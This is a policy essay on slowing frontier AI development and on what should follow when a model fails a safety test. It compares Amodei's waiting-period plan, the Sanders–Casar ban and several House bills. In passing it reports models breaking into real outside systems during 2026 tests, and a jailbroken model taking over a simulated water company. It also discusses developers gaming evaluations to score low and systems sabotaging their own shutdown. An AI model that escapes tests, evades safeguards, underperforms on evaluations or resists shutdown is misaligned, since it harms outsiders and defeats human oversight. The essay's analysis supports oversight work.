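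Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own new frontier models, and Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A wait of *w* days delays research by less than *w* days, because staff can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would let them work *m* times as fast, the work they do during the wait would have taken *w*/*m* days with it. The delay is therefore *w* × (1 − 1/*m*) days.

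| How much faster research is with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | About 11 days | 45 days | About 68 days |

Anthropic's 14 days would therefore slow it down very little. An advantage of the longer wait is that it slows research very little if new models barely help with it, and a lot if they speed it up dramatically. If self-improvement is the danger, the rule has the most effect when the danger is greatest. But even a 90-day wait can't delay research by more than 90 days per model, so it would not by itself stop a runaway process in which each model was many times better than the last.

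### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The act would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

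Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This preclearance would start earlier than a test before release. A company that broke the rules could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

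With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal, and the sponsors have given two. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models might already qualify. The press release, reposted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a much higher bar by requiring a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity.

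| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | AI companies' work on more advanced systems | After at least six months |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Never |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Advanced AI development | When a new department has rules and a review process |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a much more capable model to build its successors | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait |
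| Amodei's thresholds | Training or deployment of models whose abilities outrun their safety | When safety has improved enough |

The condition for ending a pause may have nothing to do with how dangerous the models are. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Ordinary political deadlock could make that pause last for years. The pause in the superintelligence bill has a similar weakness, since it would last until a department that doesn't yet exist had hired its staff and written its rules.

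Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar thinks pacing development is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he responded to Amodei's November essay by insisting on a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

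### What the 2026 incidents add

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside organisations' real computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training that summer. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the breach of Hugging Face had forced OpenAI's pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

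The incidents support the claim that testing a model before release can be too late. An internal OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face breach, so a rule about public release would not yet have applied to it. The tests did reveal dangerous behaviour, but that behaviour had already harmed outsiders.

These incidents are weaker evidence that development as a whole has to slow down. MeriTalk reports that a mistake in setting up a test gave Meta's model internet access, and better security could prevent such mistakes without slowing anything else. Someone who favours the administration's approach could reasonably conclude that the government should pay for safer places to run tests. Amodei would answer that agents did things nobody had asked them to do, and that better security doesn't change what they are inclined to do if they get past it.

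The pauses also show that companies will stop some work when they are frightened enough. Sanders's office complained in September that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their promises to halt. That was unfair to OpenAI, which did stop, but only after the breach, and it decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Voluntary pauses like this limit the damage from an accident the company has noticed, but they are much less reliable for preventing one.

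### Would rivals abroad carry on?

The administration's main objection is that if American companies slow down, foreign ones will overtake them. Roll Call quoted Trump as saying in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." Jay Clayton makes a more careful version of this argument, that coming second would leave the country more exposed to its adversaries.

How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese developers carry on as before. After 18 months, the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress and the Chinese have caught up. The slowdown has given the Americans nine extra months, exactly the size of their lead. They would gain the same nine months at any reduced speed, because the Chinese catch up only when the total delay equals the lead.

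Amodei puts the US lead over China at 6 to 12 months, so if the United States slowed down alone, Chinese models would reach the same level within a year. He hopes for an extra "year or two" without losing the lead. To get that, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

He has ideas for both. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distilling American models, an American slowdown would also slow them somewhat, and the calculation above would be too pessimistic.

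But the chip controls make an agreement harder. Amodei is asking China to accept a slower pace while the United States deliberately holds China back. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. We would expect Washington to react similarly if a Chinese company proposed the reverse.

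The race argument is therefore strong against a long American pause and fairly weak against a short one. It also doesn't rule out an international agreement. The Sanders–Casar bill would make an international ban official American policy, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such a deal.

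### What would a slower pace cost?

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits, and Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths. Casar says his bill would not stop all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. But the pause would cover the most advanced models, the ones optimists expect to produce those breakthroughs.

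Suppose that if AI is delayed by a year, society loses a year of its benefits, *B*, but the chance of a catastrophe falls by *q*. If the catastrophe would do harm *C*, the delay is worthwhile when *q* × *C* is greater than *B*. If the catastrophe were as bad as losing 100 years of those benefits, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point.

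People who accept this can still disagree about slowing down, because nobody knows *q*. Soares thinks the danger is enormous, while Amodei thinks careful developers can make it very small. *q* also depends on how people use the extra year. If companies spend it preparing a larger training run, *q* could be close to zero. This is a good objection to a pause without a plan, and it is why Amodei was unimpressed by the 2023 letter.

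Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doesn't think the whole industry needs to slow down. In September, ETV Bharat reported that he had pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His approach is less disruptive than a general slowdown, because only the company with a problem has to wait. It works well when a company has found a flaw in its own model and is willing to fix it. It does little to restrain a careless rival or ease the pressure that leads companies to stop looking for flaws.

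Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down but suggested, as a compromise, that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would reduce misuse by customers, but companies could still use the withheld models to build stronger ones, which is the danger that worries Amodei most.

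### Could anyone check?

A slowdown that some companies secretly ignored would reward the least honest ones, and outsiders can't easily see what a company is doing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, makes this point about Anthropic's six-week delay. Nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or will see training begin. The author believes Anthropic did postpone something, because its share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

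A limit on very large training runs would be much easier to check than Amodei's waiting period. Such runs need a great many specialised chips, so inspectors could track the chips and estimate how much computing each company was doing. To enforce the waiting period, they would have to check what staff use a model for. Staff could use the same model for safety research, which the rule allows, and for making its successor more capable, which the rule forbids. Some projects would serve both purposes.

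Evaluators working inside the companies could check this, and Amodei considers them the key to verifying any agreement. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the companies, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given these evaluators the full access they were promised.

Antitrust law may also prevent rival companies from slowing down together without government help. When competitors agree to limit what they produce, authorities may treat them as a cartel, even if their motive is safety. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, named antitrust as one of the difficulties, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

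### Would an agreed pace need agreed tests?

Amodei's thresholds can't work without evaluation, because somebody has to measure a model's abilities to know when the limit applies and its safety to know when the company may continue. He suggests that a qualified agency such as CAISI should set the thresholds, but his essay gives no numbers.

Current measurements might not be good enough to show whether a model exceeds a treaty limit. METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure, had an interval of 5 to 40 hours. That eightfold range is three doublings, or a year of progress at one doubling every four months. If a treaty set the limit at 15 hours, one government could argue in good faith that the model was well below it and another that it was far above.

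An agreed pace would also change what developers want from a test. At present, a high score on a programming benchmark helps sell a model. If a high score stopped the next training run, developers would have a reason to use weak prompts and short time limits, then truthfully report a low score. Independent testers would have to draw out the model's full abilities themselves, and governments would need to agree on the method.

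The Sanders–Casar bill also depends on tests, although its supporters talk more about stopping AI than measuring it. According to Roll Call, it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. To enforce the ban, the new department would need tests for deception and uplift studies, which measure how much a system helps people do things like design weapons. Both are among the slowest and least certain kinds of evaluation.

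Some ways of slowing development need much less testing. Officials could count the arithmetic operations in a training run, as the EU already does, and cap them, or they could make every company wait a fixed number of days. Neither method requires anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. But a computing cap would stop some harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones, and developers could get around it as they learned to train better models with less computing. A fixed wait would delay minor updates as long as major breakthroughs unless someone decided which models were which.

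A government that was worried enough could start with these crude limits and replace them as its tests improved, so weak evaluation isn't a decisive reason to put off slowing down. It does make slowing down more wasteful, because officials who can't identify the dangerous models have to hold back the others too. Better tests would allow a narrower slowdown and could show when it was no longer necessary. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" therefore have good reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, even though the administration wants that testing as part of a policy of not slowing down.

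## What should follow when a model fails a test?

Even a government that doesn't want to slow AI development has to decide what to do about a model that fails a test. In June 2026 the US government improvised, using an export-control power to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. A government could instead set out the consequences in advance, from a private warning to an order to stop work on the model. Harsher consequences do more damage if the test was wrong, so officials should usually need better evidence to impose them and should give the developer a better chance to object.

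### Six possible consequences

The table lists the requirements from mildest to most severe. No government has adopted this exact scheme, but each requirement is reasonable given how uncertain the tests are.

| Consequence | Evidence officials should need | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice to the developer | A credible sign of a problem | Within a few days | None, but the developer can reply |
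| Publication | A result that a second team has reproduced | About 30 days after the notice, or later if the details would help attackers | The developer can ask for deletions and attach a response |
| Required fix | The model probably gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere | A fixed date, usually within weeks | An outside technical panel |
| Limited release to vetted users | The same, plus evidence that the safeguards fail | A fresh decision every 30 days | A hearing within about 10 days |
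| Delay for everyone | A serious question that testers haven't answered | A fixed end date | A hearing before any extension |
| Order to stop using or developing the model | Strong evidence that severe harm is close | A short emergency order, then a full decision | A hearing, then a court |

Officials can justify a short delay with weaker evidence than they would need to require a fix, because the delay ends by itself. Suppose a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, and a 30-day delay would give the developer time to prevent it but cost society $50 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. If the restriction lasted a year and cost $600 million, that chance would have to exceed 60%. Officials could therefore restrict a model for the first month on a suspicion, but they should need much more evidence to keep the restriction in place by the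 sixth month.

Officials shouldn't have to go through the milder steps first if people are in immediate danger. For open-weight models, the last three consequences work only before release, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

### One failure, step by step

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June and gives it to government testers on 1 May. A week later, the testers find a wording that gets past the safeguards. When they use it, the model takes over a simulated water company in 6 of 10 runs.

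The testers tell the developer that day. They check the records for cheating, then repeat the test with the best model already on sale. If that model did as well, blocking the new one would protect hardly anyone, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. But the model on sale fails all ten times. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

By 15 May a second team has reproduced the result. The agency prepares a public summary without the wording and gives the developer until 29 May to block the technique. The developer trains a new filter, and the testers try 300 variations without success. The true success rate could still be as high as 1%, so an attacker might succeed ten times in 1,000 attempts.

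On 1 June the agency allows a limited release to water companies and security firms, which can use the model to find their own weaknesses. The public release is delayed by a month, to 1 July, while testers make another 3,000 attempts. If those all fail too, the plausible success rate drops to about 0.1% and the public release goes ahead.

An order to stop would make sense only if things went much worse, for example if the developer ignored the agency and released the model to everyone on 1 June, and criminals then started using it against real water companies. Even then, officials could suspend public access and let the defenders keep theirs.

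### What the federal bills would do

Four House bills take very different approaches to a failed test. None appears to have had a full House vote by early December 2026.

Representative Jay Obernolte's CAISI bill would leave the government able only to give private notice of a failed test and perhaps publish the result. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. It would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte also tried to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. Roll Call's account doesn't mention any power for CAISI over a model's release.

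Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went much further with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

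The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put heavier duties on bigger companies. Any developer of a frontier model would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large developer would also need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. This auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, so a company couldn't pass by writing itself weak rules.

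The licensed auditor would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will carry out the recommended fixes, and the auditor another 7 to say whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill does not plainly require the developer to make the fixes. That would depend on rules the Commerce Department must write on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

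The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

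An emergency order would work like this:

1. The secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days. The secretary has 30 days to decide, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only with a new written finding.
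5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Courts could not review the provisional order before a final order, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore wait 45 days for court review, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was unavailable.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler announced in September and introduced on 10 November, would have the NSA test every covered model before release for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would test again whenever a developer substantially changed a released model. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, so the bill combines a required fix with a delay. MeriTalk mentions no standard of proof for those recommendations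 and no right of appeal, and the bill would be much weaker without them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a response in proportion to the danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) suggests measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

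The Kill Switch Act would not let the government act on a failed test alone. It could act only after an incident outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill therefore might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an OpenAI test. Rep. Lieu has also said that the current text wouldn't affect open-weight models, according to his office's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*.

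The bills differ a great deal in what happens if officials do nothing.

| Bill | What triggers a consequence | Strongest consequence | If officials miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | No binding trigger reported | None reported | Nothing changes |
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor's finding or an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension of development, release or internal use | The emergency order lapses |
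| American AI Security Act | A review before release | No release until the developer follows the recommendations | The developer can release the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Shutdown | The order stays in force |

In the water-company example, CAISI could only warn the developer under Obernolte's bill. The NSA would have up to 60 days to review the model and, if it finished on time, could generally block the release until the developer fixed the flaw. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor would recommend a fix, and the commerce secretary could intervene if the flaw threatened enough people. The Department of Homeland Security could use emergency powers only after the model was in use and an incident had occurred.

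### Should the consequences be binding?

The main argument for binding consequences is that a failed test may change nothing without them. A developer could read the notice about the water company on 8 May and still release the model on 1 June. Many developers would fix the flaw anyway, to protect their customers and reputations. But developers that are careless or afraid of losing to a rival are the most likely to ignore a warning, and a voluntary system has the least influence over them.

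Publication would help somewhat. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive the auditor's opinion of a company's planned fixes, and the public would get a redacted version of the assessment. A company that rejected an important fix would have to explain its decision to customers and perhaps to a court. This could work quite well on a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but less well on one whose users don't care whether it makes the fix.

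Fines also have to be large enough to deter companies. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine of up to $1 million a day is less than 2% of that, so the company might choose to pay rather than comply. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or 18% of daily revenue, and anyone who did it wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day is about 36%. Few executives would risk prison, so the emergency orders would probably work even where the fines alone did not.

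Critics of binding consequences worry that developers would share less with testers whose findings could hurt them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by making access compulsory. A very large developer would have to give its auditor unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, and the auditor would have to report any important limits on what it could see. But Congress can't require the kind of open discussion that UK AISI has with developers.

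The Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing is useful because, without it, anything a red team found could trigger a shutdown, and developers would have a reason to stop looking. But the exemption seems too broad, because it might also cover an agent that escapes from a test and attacks a real company. Congress could exempt what a model does inside the test environment and still cover what it does to outsiders.

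Developers could also tune their models to pass the test. The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act have different strengths in preventing this. The NSA could keep its questions classified, which makes it hard to train on them, but every developer would face a single tester with the same blind spots. Several licensed auditors would use different methods, and the Commerce Department could revoke an auditor's licence once its methods were out of date. However, developers could look for an auditor with an easy test. The department could order a repeat assessment to check an auditor's findings, much as was done in the Gujarat pollution trial. That would discourage the worst shopping around if the department used the power often enough for auditors to expect it.

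The last main objection is that an agency would err toward refusal. Officials would be blamed if they approved a model and people died, but if they held back a safe model for six months, the people it would have helped might never find out. The drug-approval delays before 1992 show that holding back safe products can do serious harm, although a shortage of reviewers was also a large part of that problem.

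Deadlines can counter this bias, especially if restrictions end when officials fail to act. The FRONTIER Act does this well. The secretary must keep issuing new written findings to keep a model off the market, and must lift an order once the danger has passed. The American AI Security Act goes further and lets an untested model onto the market, which is harder to defend when the delay is the government's fault and the danger may be real. The Kill Switch Act instead favors keeping restrictions in place. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request is denied if the department doesn't answer within five days. The bill also sets no end date for an order. These rules might be right for the first few days of an emergency, but they are too harsh for anything longer.

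Licensed auditors might also err toward caution. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already pointed out the problem and recommended a suitable fix, so it would have a reason to list every doubt. This might offset its wish to please the developer, but it could also bury one serious warning among 50 minor ones.

Politicians might also use these powers for their own purposes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official. A secretary could threaten a company the president disliked, or spare one the president favoured. The bill would require the secretary to tell Congress about an emergency order within three days and to publish every final order, though not provisional ones. These are real safeguards, but Congress could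 add a stronger one by requiring an independent panel to agree before any final order.

Even without a law, though, officials have considerable power over developers. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Act, if the Commerce Department had acted against Fable 5 on that ground, it would have had to give written reasons, offer a hearing and let the order lapse. It could also have limited the order to versions of the model without a working block on Amazon's technique. But an official could avoid these rules by citing a lesser security risk and using export controls again, so Congress would need to close that gap too.

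### A floor or a ceiling for the states

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. If a federal rule is a floor, states can demand more, but if it is a ceiling, they can't. For example, if federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, the state could enforce its shorter deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

The dispute in Congress began with the Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. It would have overridden certain state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the wording could override three state laws on frontier developers, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said that California's and Illinois's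 laws would survive.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no three-year limit. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal law.

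The word "new" might exempt duties that states had already enacted, or it might mean any duty that federal law doesn't impose. The second reading is plausible because the bill says states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws. Illinois's compulsory audits, due to start in 2028, could depend on which reading a court chose.

Rep. Obernolte's office (2026), in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, argues for one national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. This makes sense for frontier models, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California and Illinois required different tests, that one model would usually have to pass both. A strict enough rule in one large state could in effect become national policy, even though voters in other states had no say in it.

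Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, objected that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it worse than nothing. States acted while Congress was still debating, and a state law could protect people if a future commerce secretary neglected the federal one. A federal ceiling therefore makes much more sense if the federal rules are strong and enforced.

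According to a summary dated 19 November, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal rules and override only the weaker ones. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, as Lau and colleagues report. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the revised text by late November.

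The rewrite would satisfy many of the bill's critics, but it gives industry less reason to support the bill. Companies that would have accepted audits and emergency orders in exchange for a single set of rules would now have to follow both federal and state rules. A compromise might let the federal standard override state laws for a few years, starting only after the Commerce Department has licensed enough auditors to make its system work.

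### What the midterms change

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January 2027 they will decide which bills reach the House floor. Lieu, who will hold the party's fourth-ranking House post, wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before then. If it doesn't, all four bills expire on 3 January and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill that would set minimum federal requirements for testing, auditing and disclosure.

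The new Democratic majorities aren't large enough to make law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump can still veto what passes, and if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. That much Republican support looks very unlikely for anything as strong as Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence.

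A narrower bill has a better chance. The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the American AI Security Act all have Republican sponsors, and no member of the Science Committee voted against making CAISI permanent. But each of the three stronger bills would require Trump to accept something he has resisted or might dislike. The American AI Security Act comes close to the preclearance his June order ruled out, and the FRONTIER Act would limit his own power to restrict models. He may want a single national standard enough to accept some of this, which is another reason Trahan's rewrite could make the bill harder to enact.

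Democratic committee chairs don't need Trump's signature to summon AI executives and officials and ask why CAISI stopped publishing its reports. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress to examine how companies disclose safety incidents. Hearings can't make a developer fix a model, but they could reveal failed tests that are now secret and how often developers ignored them. That would be some of the best evidence either side could get on whether binding consequences are necessary.

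States may also act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so more states could copy Illinois's audits. Lieu has asked companies whether they want rules from the federal government or from 50 states. If several more states pass such laws in 2027, companies that now prefer voluntary testing may come to favor a binding federal law.
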